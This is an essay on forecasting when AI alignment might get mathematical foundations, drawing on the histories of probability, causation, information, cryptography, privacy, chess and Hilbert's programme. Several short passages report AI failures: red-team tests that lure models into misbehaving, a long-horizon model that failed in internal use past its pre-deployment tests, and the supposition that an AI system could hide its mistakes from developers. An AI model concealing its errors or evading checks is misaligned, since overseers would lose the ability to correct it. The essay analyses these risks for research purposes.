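# How long it might take to put AI alignment on mathematical foundations, and how such forecasts have fared

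## What it means to turn Friendly AI into mathematics

Friendly AI is the older name for an artificial intelligence whose goals stay good for people even as it makes itself more capable than they are. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used it for systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world, and for actions by those systems that benefit people and do not harm them. He published it at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

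Most researchers now use the term "alignment" for the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry *AI alignment*, on the forum LessWrong, compares the task to pointing a rocket in the right direction. The entry, last revised in February 2025, still treats "good" and "advanced agent" as placeholders for ideas under debate.

Since about 2000, some researchers have held that placeholders are not good enough for an AI far more capable than people. Someone has to replace them with definitions exact enough to prove theorems about, which is called formalisation, and that work takes years or decades. People have long guessed how many years formalisation would take, both in alignment and in older fields.

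### The case for proof and the case for testing

Suppose someone asks a machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and the machine converts the solar system into computer hardware to do it. Everyone who hears this story knows that something has gone wrong, but as Yudkowsky noted in 2001, they are relying on complex judgement of their own. The instruction contained none of that judgement, and writing it down is hard. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm use thought experiments from moral philosophy to show how hard this is.

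Self-improvement makes matters worse. Suppose an AI rewrites its own code 10,000 times, and each rewrite, checked only by testing, has an independent 99.9% chance of preserving its goals. The chance that the goals survive every rewrite is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The steps of a proof don't have separate chances of failing like this. Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2005 remark, which MIRI reprinted in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), that if a system of axioms is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

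In most of that 2013 post, MIRI warned against expecting too much from proofs. A proof gives no certainty that an AI is friendly, because the definition of "friendly" may omit something people care about and the proof may contain an error. MIRI nevertheless wrote of an unproven design, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The post's arguments justify much less confidence in an unproven design, but they don't show that it would definitely fail.

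Nate Soares, writing for MIRI in 2015, argued that extensive testing is essential but insufficient without an understanding of why a search process produces good solutions. He cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell had a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds designs by trial and selection) build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design ignored the capacitors a human engineer would have used. Instead, the tracks on its circuit board acted as a radio receiver, and the circuit amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had tested designs only in a simulation without radio waves, they would have had no warning that a design could fail this way.

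OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a page that Fortune (2025) reported on that March, the company says it used to imagine human-level AI arriving in a single jump, which people could only prepare for by rehearsing. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to release the current one, watch it, and correct what goes wrong. It does not expect to foresee the problems through theory alone, though it says future AI might make formal verification (machine-checked proof that software meets a specification) practical.

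In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says the company measures misbehaviour by having one AI try to lure the model under test into acting badly and another grade the transcript. By that measure, which he calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, after fairly simple changes to their training that required no theorem. Leike adds that all this is alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce. He calls the problem unsolved for models whose actions people cannot follow.

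In a more recent case, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running tasks failed, during limited use inside the company, in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. The company counts this in favour of learning by deployment. A reader of Soares would point out that the tests missed the failures. Both are right, and the episode is consistent with both theories because OpenAI could switch the model off and try again. The two camps disagree about whether that will remain possible. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which has a single author and is not an official position, argues that if an experiment may kill everyone, scientific honour does not oblige anyone to run it.

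Belief in proof has also spread beyond MIRI. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues for proof over treating neural networks as black boxes. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), written for ARIA, a British state research agency, makes a related argument.

### Muehlhauser's three stages

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, described what formalisation involves in a short 2013 essay, *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. A problem begins as philosophy, when people argue about a vague idea and slowly make it more precise. It becomes mathematics when someone finds definitions that allow proof, and engineering when someone builds a thing that works. His main example was inferring causes from data, which took centuries to pass through all three stages. He placed most parts of the Friendly AI problem near the start, though colleagues had turned toy versions of a few questions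 about self-modifying agents into mathematics.

Two of his examples deserve a closer look, because they came out differently.

Induction is reasoning from what one has observed to what one will observe next. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact rule for it. Fix a universal computer, one that can run any program, and write both programs and observations as strings of bits. The weight of an observed string x is

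M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the shortest programs p whose output begins with x

where "shortest" means that no part of p is superfluous. A 10-bit program adds 1/1,024 to the sum and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple explanations count for more. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 on the end. Solomonoff went on to prove that if any computable process generates the data, the squared errors of these predictions, added up over all future time, have an expected total of at most (K × ln 2)/2, where K is the length of the shortest program for that process. The rule makes a limited amount of error, and then it has essentially learned.

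Muehlhauser reports that some sophisticated thinkers thought this solved a very old problem. He disagreed, for reasons that he called relatively subtle and did not spell out. One gap is visible from the definition. Every hypothesis in the sum is a program, but no program can compute M, so a reasoner that used the rule could not appear in any of its own hypotheses, even though a real machine is part of the world it reasons about.

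Soares described another gap in Solomonoff's rule. Its hypotheses predict observations, but it doesn't specify what objects they are about. A machine with even a very simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, would have to find the carbon atoms in its best model of the world, and still find them after replacing that model with one built from protons and electrons. In 2015 nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power.

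Superrationality went better. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, introduced the idea in 1983 for games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so standard game theory recommends it, and two players who follow that advice get 1 point each. Hofstadter objected that two players who know they reason alike also know they will make the same choice. He concluded that they should cooperate, because their only possible outcomes are 3 points each or 1 point each.

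In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz gave a mathematical account of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by letting the players be computer programs that read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can do so safely, but it fails to cooperate with a partner whose code differs by even a comma. Patrick LaVictoire and other participants in MIRI's workshops found a more robust program, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two such programs meet, and let S be the statement "both cooperate". If S had a proof, each program could find a proof that the other cooperates, and so each would cooperate. The programs' axioms are strong enough to prove this fact, "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, any such system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement, so S is provable and both programs cooperate.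 Against a program that always defects, the same program finds no proof and defects.

Muehlhauser judged that this captured superrationality "for the most part", and that some of the engineering existed too. The qualification seems fair, because Hofstadter had in mind people who merely believe they think alike, and people cannot read each other's source code.

Muehlhauser's main claim, drawn from cases like these, was that humans are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out. He offered Solomonoff induction as evidence, which is weak support for a claim about humans in general. There is still a decent reason to believe it, because a badly engineered machine tends to fail where its builders can see it, whereas an omission in a definition is harder to notice when the definition still yields true theorems.

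In cryptography, Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption system would be as hard as factoring a large number. Soon afterwards Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's proof was correct, but his definition of an attack did not cover that trick. Cryptographers discover such omissions because people enjoy breaking codes. MIRI thought that friendliness would be even harder to define, since it involves so much philosophy.

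Two years later, Soares, at the same institute, was more optimistic. He wrote that people are poor at predicting technology but have a reasonable record of laying foundations for it decades ahead, as Turing and Church did for computation, Kolmogorov for probability, and Shannon for chess.

### Three durations under one word

A forecast that "alignment will take thirty years" could refer to the time needed for any one of the three stages or for all three together.

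The time to a definition runs from an informal idea to a formal version that specialists accept. It is the hardest to measure, because people can reasonably choose different starting points and may disagree about whether a formal version is acceptable. Superrationality took 21 years if Tennenholtz's version counts and 30 if only the MIRI workshops' version does. Someone who thinks that letting programs read source code addresses a different problem would say that superrationality still has no acceptable formal definition.

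The time to a theorem runs from the definition to a proof of the result that people wanted. Solomonoff published his rule in 1964 and the proof of its error bound 14 years later, in 1978. The start and end of this kind of period are much easier to date, but it may never end if the hoped-for theorem is false.

The time to a working system comes last. In 1950, Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfect chess by working through the tree of possible moves. Soares counted 46 years from that explanation to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion. (Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996 and a match in 1997, so even this figure depends on which win is counted.) A practical program could not search the full tree, so programmers spent those decades on shortcuts and faster machines.

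Chess already had a clear definition of success, checkmate, which took no philosophy to work out, so the 46 years are not a sound estimate for alignment. If Muehlhauser is right about where people are weak, most of the uncertainty about Friendly AI is in how long it will take to define the problem, and chess provides no data on that.

The stages also don't always come in order. Soares acknowledged that researchers were already making neural networks more capable by trial and error, without a theory of why they worked so well. Muehlhauser used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline" to describe the subject, which is urgent because practice can get ahead of theory.

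### What a forecast must contain

A common way to estimate such waits is to see how long similar past cases took. These cases form the reference class, and much of the argument is over which ones belong in it. Soares's reference class consists of people who put foundations under a field. Nearly all of them succeeded, because he picked them for their success. A list of attempts to formalise something, including forgotten ones, would show a lower success rate.

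The class of "philosophical problems" has the opposite fault. A commenter on *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* observes that once someone solves a philosophical problem, people stop calling it philosophy and hand it to a science. Counting only the problems still called philosophical would therefore make it look as if philosophers never solve anything. Choosing cases by how they looked at the start, before anyone knew the outcome, would correct both faults. This is hard to do because historians of mathematics did not keep records with that purpose in mind.

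Forecasters also have track records, which can be judged by calibration, or how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, but a single forecast can be graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

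A forecast can be checked only if it states an event, a date and a probability. A sceptic and an enthusiast must be able to agree on whether the event has happened. They could agree that someone has published a proof of a particular theorem, but not that "alignment is solved", at least while the meaning of "aligned" is itself the open question. A prediction without a date can never be shown to be wrong. Leike's judgement that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" has this problem, though it may be reasonable.

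The probability is the part of a forecast that people most easily omit, because a goal sounds so much like a forecast. In July 2023, episode *24* (2023) of the podcast AXRP introduced a new team at OpenAI that would attempt to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years. That gives a date, mid-2027, and a loosely defined event, but no probability. A team may announce such a goal whether it thinks success is likely or thinks the odds are one in ten and the attempt is worth making. If the date passes without a solution, only the first team was overconfident, and an outsider can't tell from the announcement alone which team it was.

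## How long other fields took to become mathematical

Anyone who wants to predict when alignment will have a mathematical theory needs some record of how long such theories have taken. In a 2015 post for MIRI, Soares suggested that probability was a particularly good analogy, because philosophers and mathematicians had spent hundreds of years trying to formalise their ideas about uncertainty, and reasoning themselves into paradoxes, before Andrei Kolmogorov and others succeeded. Causation, information, the secrecy of messages and the privacy of data have similar histories. For each of the five subjects, it is fairly easy to find the definition that specialists now start from and the year it appeared. It is harder to say when the work began, and estimates of how long it took depend mostly on that starting year.

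### Probability

In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. In one of Pascal's examples, two players have each staked 32 coins on being the first to win three rounds, and they stop when one has won two rounds and the other has won one. If they played one more round, the leader would either win all 64 coins or be tied and entitled to 32. He is therefore sure of 32 and has an even chance of the other 32, so he should take 48. Pascal reached this correct answer without defining probability.

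Jacob Bernoulli's definition of probability, published in 1713, divides the number of equally likely cases in which an event happens by the number of all equally likely cases. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, count this definition as the foundation of probability theory for the next 200 years. Its weak point is that somebody has to decide which cases are equally likely.

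In 1889 Joseph Bertrand showed that two seemingly valid methods could give different probabilities for the same event. He considered the chance that two points chosen at random on a sphere lie within a sixth of a degree of each other. The first method takes the share of the sphere's surface that lies that close to the first point, which is about 2 in a million. The second uses the great circle through both points. This circle contains 2,160 arcs of a sixth of a degree, and the second point has to fall in one of the two arcs next to the first, so the chance is 2/2,160, or about 1 in 1,000. Bertrand thought both answers equally valid and the question badly posed. In 1909 Émile Borel showed that the second method was wrong to treat equal arcs as equally likely. A thin bundle of great circles through the first point is narrow near that point and widest a quarter of the way round the sphere, so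 the second point is less likely to fall in an arc next to the first than in one farther round.

Borel did this with the old theory, 24 years before Kolmogorov's axioms. Soares's account of a field trapped in paradox is therefore a little too dramatic, though Shafer and Vovk agree that confusion over such puzzles helped make people want a better theory. David Hilbert had asked for axioms in 1900, and several people tried to supply them. Ugo Broggi, Hilbert's doctoral student, proposed two in 1907 and wrongly claimed that a rule for adding finitely many probabilities implied the rule for infinitely many. As late as 1912 Henri Poincaré wrote that "one can hardly give a satisfactory definition of probability". Richard von Mises based his theory on infinite sequences of outcomes that no gambler could beat by choosing when to bet. In 1939 Jean Ville pointed out that a gambler who also varied the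 bet size might still beat them.

Evgeny Slutsky had the most useful idea, in 1922. To make the theory purely mathematical, he proposed to remove the word "probability" and the equally likely cases, and simply assign numbers that add up correctly. Kolmogorov's book of 1933 did this in full. His theory starts with a set Ω of outcomes and a collection of events, which are sets of outcomes. If A is an event then so is "not A", and if A₁, A₂, ... are events then so is "at least one of them". A function P gives each event a number from 0 to 1, with

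P(Ω) = 1 and P(A₁ or A₂ or ...) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + ...

whenever no two of the events can happen together. Probability theory as mathematicians now practise it follows from these rules and further definitions.

People can accept the axioms and still disagree about whether P measures how often things happen or how strongly someone believes they will. Kolmogorov thought that the axioms should come with an account of their real meaning, and wrote two pages on it. Maurice Fréchet said in 1937 that all the necessary parts had been available since Borel's work of 1909, and that Kolmogorov's achievement, 24 years after that work, was to bring them together and take responsibility for saying that nothing more was needed.

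### Causes in general

Muehlhauser's main example of a formalised idea was causation in general, as in "Smoking makes lung cancer more likely." When a claim is about the cause of one event, such as "Bob got lung cancer because he smoked", researchers call its subject actual causation.

David Hume wrote in 1748 that one thing causes another if the second would not have existed without the first. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) still presents Hume's "but-for" test as the root of work on causes in AI. In 1921 the geneticist Sewall Wright published path analysis, a method that made part of the idea numerical. He drew arrows from causes to effects and gave each arrow a coefficient, but a user of the method had to know already which arrows to draw. If A affects B with a coefficient of 0.5 and B affects C with 0.4, and nothing else connects them, the correlation between A and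 C should be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* traces the equations now in use to Wright, and the present framework to a 1995 paper by Judea Pearl. In this framework, a causal model consists of variables and, for each variable the model explains, an equation that determines its value from the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged.

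*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives an artificial example in which locations have an average altitude of 1,000 metres and an average temperature of 10 degrees, and higher places are colder. Someone who reads 9 degrees on a thermometer should raise their estimate of the altitude to 1,015 metres, but someone who cools the place to 9 degrees with a machine should leave the estimate at 1,000. Kolmogorov's axioms alone cannot express this difference between observing a temperature and setting it.

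Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines showed in a 1993 book how to recover some of the arrows in a causal diagram from data. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each wet the grass and have no other connection. Rain and the sprinkler are independent over all days, but they are correlated on days when the grass is wet, because if it didn't rain the sprinkler must have run. In a chain, where A causes B and B causes C, A and C are correlated overall but independent once B is fixed. A program can therefore tell the two arrangements apart without an experiment, if there is no hidden common cause and the effects do not happen to cancel.

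Whether this counts as finished depends on how much agreement one wants. Park and colleagues complain that causality still has no universally agreed axioms, since economists and medical researchers often use a competing framework. They propose to build new axioms on top of Kolmogorov's. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), however, describes general causality as precisely defined in every existing framework. Both descriptions are accurate, because there are several exact definitions and people get work done with each.

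### Information, secrecy and privacy

The other three ideas are younger, and engineers or statisticians with a practical problem did most of the work.

Harry Nyquist worked out in 1924 that the speed of a telegraph grows with the logarithm of the number of different signals it can send. In 1928 Ralph Hartley took n log s as the amount of information in a message of n symbols from an alphabet of s. He deliberately ignored what the message meant to anybody. He also treated all symbols alike, although a "q" in English is rarer than an "e" and the "u" after it is no news at all. Claude Shannon's paper of 1948 took account of this. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., its information per symbol, which he called entropy, is

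H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...)

A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives 0.47 bits because its tosses are easier to predict. Shannon proved that no lossless code can use fewer bits per symbol on average than the source's entropy, H, and that some codes come as close to H as one likes. Like Hartley, he set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering.

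A year later he published a definition of secrecy. A cipher is perfectly secret if seeing the encrypted text does not change the probability of any message, so that P(message | encrypted text) = P(message). He also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages, so in practice the key has to be as long as everything one wants to send. Almost nobody can manage keys that long, and nearly every cipher in daily use fails to meet Shannon's definition.

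In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined semantic security, a standard that practical ciphers could meet. A cipher is semantically secure if seeing the encrypted text barely helps an attacker with a feasible amount of computation work out anything about the message. When anyone can encrypt, meeting this standard requires encryption to involve chance, which surprised people. If a message always encrypted to the same text, an attacker could encrypt "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. The definition did not cover attackers who can get texts of their choice decrypted, the kind of attack Rivest had used to defeat Rabin's system. In 1990, Moni Naor and Moti Yung published a definition of security against a version of that attack and a construction that met it.

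Privacy has the most instructive history of the three. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that published statistics should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without them. This is the same idea as Goldwasser and Micali's, applied to a database, but Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful publication can achieve it. For example, if an attacker knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average in her country, a table of average heights reveals her height, even if she was never in the survey.

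In the same year Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published a more modest definition, now called differential privacy. Take any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data. A randomised method M of answering questions satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible answers,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

where ε is a small number that measures how much privacy is lost. Consider a survey on an embarrassing subject. Each person tosses a coin in secret, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes replies "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The statistician can still estimate the true share of yeses from the total. Under this definition the short woman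 has no protection against the table of heights. She has a guarantee that taking part in the survey adds little to what anyone can find out about her, and somebody else has to decide how small ε should be.

### Counting the years

The table gives a conventional starting date for each case and an equally defensible alternative. It includes chess as an example of the last stage, from a theory to a working system.

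| Idea | Start and end | Years | Another start | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Pascal and Fermat 1654, Kolmogorov 1933 | 279 | Hilbert asks for axioms, 1900 | 33 |
| Causation in general | Hume 1748, Pearl 1995 | 247 | Wright's path analysis, 1921 | 74 |
| Information | Nyquist 1924, Shannon 1948 | 24 | Morse's first telegraph line, 1844 | 104 |
| Secrecy | Shannon 1949, Goldwasser and Micali 1982 | 33 | Kerckhoffs's rules for ciphers, 1883 | 99 |
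| Privacy | Dalenius 1977, differential privacy 2006 | 29 | Warner's randomised surveys, 1965 | 41 |
| Chess (working system) | Shannon 1950, Deep Blue 1997 | 47 | Torres y Quevedo's machine, 1914 | 83 |

Morse's code gave "e", the most common letter in English, a single dot, so telegraphers already knew that predictable symbols should take less time to send. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Stanley Warner's 1965 surveys worked much like the survey with the coins.

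Excluding chess, the median is 33 years in the first column and 74 in the second. Using the earlier start in every row gives a median of 104 years, and using the later start gives 33. End dates matter less, since nobody would move any of the five by more than about a decade.

By each of the later dates, someone had asked for an exact account or begun to write one down, while the earlier dates mostly mark when people first had the idea or first needed it. For Friendly AI, the corresponding dates are very far apart. Counting from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, published in 2001, the wait is 25 years so far, which is longer than the wait for information and shorter than the other four, all counted from their later dates. But people have asked what is good for people since antiquity, and Jeremy Bentham proposed to calculate it in 1789. A forecaster who says "these things take about thirty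 years" is counting from the later dates, perhaps without noticing, and should have a reason for doing so.

One possible reason is that counting from the later date leaves out the centuries when hardly anyone was working on the problem. But this method is also biased toward requests that were answered. Historians know that Hilbert's request mattered because Kolmogorov answered it, and unanswered requests are much harder to find.

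### Chess, where the goal was given

Chess shows what remains to be done once the definition exists. Soares introduced the example by citing Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that a touring chess "automaton" must contain a hidden man. Poe reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess does. He was right about the man, but his argument was bad. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, identified another of Poe's errors, the assumption that a machine able to win sometimes could as easily be made to win always.

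Shannon also worked out why no machine could play perfect chess by searching the full tree of moves. He estimated that a position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. He therefore proposed that the machine look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions. A queen counted for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1, with small deductions for weak pawns and a small bonus for freedom of movement. He described two of the coefficients as his own rough estimates.

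Programs improved on that plan for decades. Deep Blue, which could examine some 200 million positions a second, beat Garry Kasparov in their 1997 match. IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming* describes the result as a shock to most people but not to those who had followed chess computers closely over the previous 50 years. The length of the wait also depends partly on which milestone counts as the finish. According to *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010), a machine called Belle was the first to earn a Master rating, in 1983. Using that milestone would make the wait 33 years instead of 47. By 1914, Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had already built a device that could always force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king.

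The scoring formula is a crude stand-in for what the player wants, and a strong search will sometimes find moves that score well but lose the game. Programmers could tolerate this because they could see from checkmate when the formula had produced bad moves, and then adjust it. The same problem arises in alignment, but nobody has a test equivalent to checkmate for human values.

### One idea that has held out

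The examples so far are all successes, possibly excepting the axioms of causality. Actual causation, the question about Bob, is a useful test because it remains open even though it has drawn on the same philosophers and mathematics, and some of the same people have worked on it.

Hume's but-for test fails on simple cases. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so by Hume's test she did not break it. Pearl offered a formal definition of actual causation in 2000. Halpern and Pearl replaced it in 2001, and revised their definition in 2005 after a counterexample appeared in 2003. More counterexamples followed, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) gave a third version. Roughly, C caused E if both happened and there are some other facts such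 that, if they are held as they actually were, E would not have happened without C. Under this definition Suzy's throw is a cause, because if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never touched the bottle and remove her throw, the bottle survives, while no such fact makes Billy's throw a cause.

The answer still depends on the model. If its only variables are the two throws and the bottle, the throws are symmetrical and no definition can distinguish them. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that C may cause E in one model and not in a closely related one, and they think it an advantage that people can then argue about which model is better. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) concludes that such judgements are subjective.

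Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's first definition of actual causation, which he says everyone has now rejected. He then adds twelve definitions of his own and recommends one. He persuasively blames the field's usual method, in which researchers collect examples that existing definitions get wrong and write a new definition that gets them right. He doubts this can ever succeed on its own, because "there are too many examples and even more intuitions".

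The disagreement has continued since. Two philosophers, Andreas and Günther, proposed seven definitions between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them into three rival schools. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) proves that the newest gives the same verdict as one of the earlier six in every model the pair allow, and that it also has an equivalent version in the school it was supposed to replace. He also points out that the pair changed their minds about the right verdicts on some of their test cases. Beckers is a competitor, but the equivalences are theorems that anyone can check. According to *Counterfactual Spaces*, some researchers have stopped looking for a single definition and accept several.

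Counted from Hume, the wait has lasted 278 years, one year less than probability took from Pascal and Fermat. Adding it to the other five waits, counted from their conventional starting dates, raises the median from 33 years to 140, whenever the problem is solved and even if it never is. The later starting date for this problem is 1973, when David Lewis published his influential analysis of causes in terms of what would otherwise have happened. Counted from then, the wait is 53 years so far, and the median of all six waits from their later starting dates stays at 33 years. The median is a poor basis for a forecast because one extra case can quadruple it or leave it unchanged, depending on the starting dates. One unsolved problem is also not enough to estimate a failure rate.

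### Useful before rigorous

People used the ideas in most of these fields before anyone had defined them precisely. Before probability had axioms, actuaries used it for life insurance, and in the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann used it to explain why heat does not flow back to where it came from. Wright's followers drew causal diagrams for seventy years before Pearl formalized them. People sent telegrams and secret messages long before Shannon developed mathematical theories of communication and secrecy.

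Soares accepted part of this. He wrote that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without any formal theory of probability, although they would have lacked the tools to say when their methods work and when they fail. In the discussion under his post, he cited Pearl's work on probabilistic networks as a case where theory made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. The introduction to Edge's *Engines of Evidence* goes further, saying that these networks completely overshadowed rule-based AI within a few years. A commenter, Jacob Cannell, instead remembered probabilistic networks taking over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while hand-built systems dominated most others, including vision and speech, for decades. He wrote that neural networks were finally replacing hand-built systems in most fields, though as far as he knew not yet in robotics.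 Neither side offered figures. Cannell's account better fits the later history of vision and speech, where hand-built systems lost to neural networks, which had even less theory behind them.

Ciphers are the main exception. An actuary with a slightly wrong theory loses some money and corrects the tables, but a general whose cipher has been broken may not find out, because the codebreakers have every reason to keep quiet. That a cipher has worked so far is therefore weak evidence that it is secure. The argument over whether AI can do without foundations is partly about whether developers will be able to see an AI system's mistakes and correct them, as the actuary does, or whether the system could hide its mistakes, as the codebreakers hide their success.

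### Which cases resemble human values

Probability and information became mathematical when people agreed to leave out part of each concept. Slutsky dropped the meaning of "probability", and Shannon dropped the meaning of messages. The resulting theories were still useful because an insurer or a telephone company could supply the missing part. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did much the same for preferences in the 1940s. They showed that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the average of some numerical score. A torturer can meet their conditions as well as a nurse can, because the conditions leave out whether a person's goals are good, which is what matters for an AI that is supposed to have good goals.

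The questions Soares compared with Kolmogorov's were how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty about logic, and how it should build models of the world at several levels. Probability is a fair precedent for these questions, which are about reasoning and leave out what the reasoner wants, but it is a bad precedent for predicting when someone will define "good for people".

Secrecy and privacy are closer to alignment in one respect, because their definitions have to hold against someone looking for flaws. An AI that searches hard for plans with a high score will find whatever its designers forgot to include, even if it has no ill will. But Goldwasser and Micali could define what an attacker must not learn without knowing what any message was about. The privacy case also shows that the natural requirement may be impossible to meet. Kenneth Arrow found a similar problem with values around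 1950, when he proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that each look fair. Dwork and her colleagues got around their own impossibility result by settling for a weaker requirement. To do the same in alignment, people would first have to agree on what they could do without.

The closest match to alignment is actual causation. A definition of actual causation, like a definition of what is good, can only be tested against what people say about particular cases, and people disagree with each other and sometimes with their earlier selves. Causation should be easier to define, since most people agree about cases like the one where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. They say Suzy's throw broke it.

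## Hilbert's forecasts for the foundations of mathematics

In his 1900 Paris lecture, David Hilbert asked for axioms of probability and for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic can never lead to a contradiction. Kolmogorov supplied the axioms of probability 33 years later. Hilbert and his colleagues pursued the proof for three decades, and in 1928 Hilbert announced that they had almost finished. By 1931 Kurt Gödel had shown that a proof of the kind they wanted almost certainly could not exist. This is the closest precedent for a promise of mathematical foundations, because Hilbert made his promise in public and reported his progress.

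### What Hilbert asked for

In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told German scientists that there were things they would never know. The Latin word he used, *ignorabimus* ("we shall not know"), became a slogan. Hilbert answered in Paris in 1900 that mathematics has no ignorabimus. *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (Glasman, 2026) recounts that he held that a finite number of logical steps must settle any mathematical question. He gave no date. One of his examples was whether Euler's constant, about 0.577, is irrational. *Tweaking the Beukers Integrals In Search of More Miraculous Irrationality Proofs* (Dougherty-Bliss, Koutschan and Zeilberger, 2021) described that problem as still wide open.

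The need for a consistency proof became more pressing after 1901, when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in set theory, on which many mathematicians hoped to build the rest of mathematics. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a single contradiction makes a system useless.

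Hilbert had proved geometry consistent by translating it into statements about numbers, but this proof relied on arithmetic being consistent, and he needed a direct proof of that. *On consistency and existence in mathematics* (2020) describes what he had around 1900 as little more than a "promissory note", and says it took 25 years of work before anyone could say what form such a proof might take. Mathematicians therefore spent most of the time before Gödel's answer working out what Hilbert was asking for.

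Hilbert set out his programme in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* divides it into two parts. Mathematicians would first write all of mathematics as axioms and rules so exact that a proof becomes a string of symbols. They would then prove that no such string ends in a contradiction, using only what Hilbert called finitary methods. He never gave a general definition of these methods, but his examples involve concrete signs, such as rows of strokes, and never assume a completed infinity. For example, anyone can see that joining 11 to 111 gives the same row as joining 111 to 11. If reasoning this simple could show that arguments about infinity are free of contradiction, critics of those arguments, led by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, would have to accept them.

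*The Practice of Finitism* (Zach 2001) describes an early success, a consistency proof for a small system with the number 0 and the operations of adding and subtracting 1. If someone had a proof of the false formula 0 ≠ 0, they could replace every variable in it with a particular number and carry out the additions and subtractions. Each line would then be a statement about particular numbers, which anyone can check. The axioms would become correct statements, and the rules lead only from correct statements to correct statements, so the last line would also have to be correct. Since 0 ≠ 0 is incorrect, no such proof exists.

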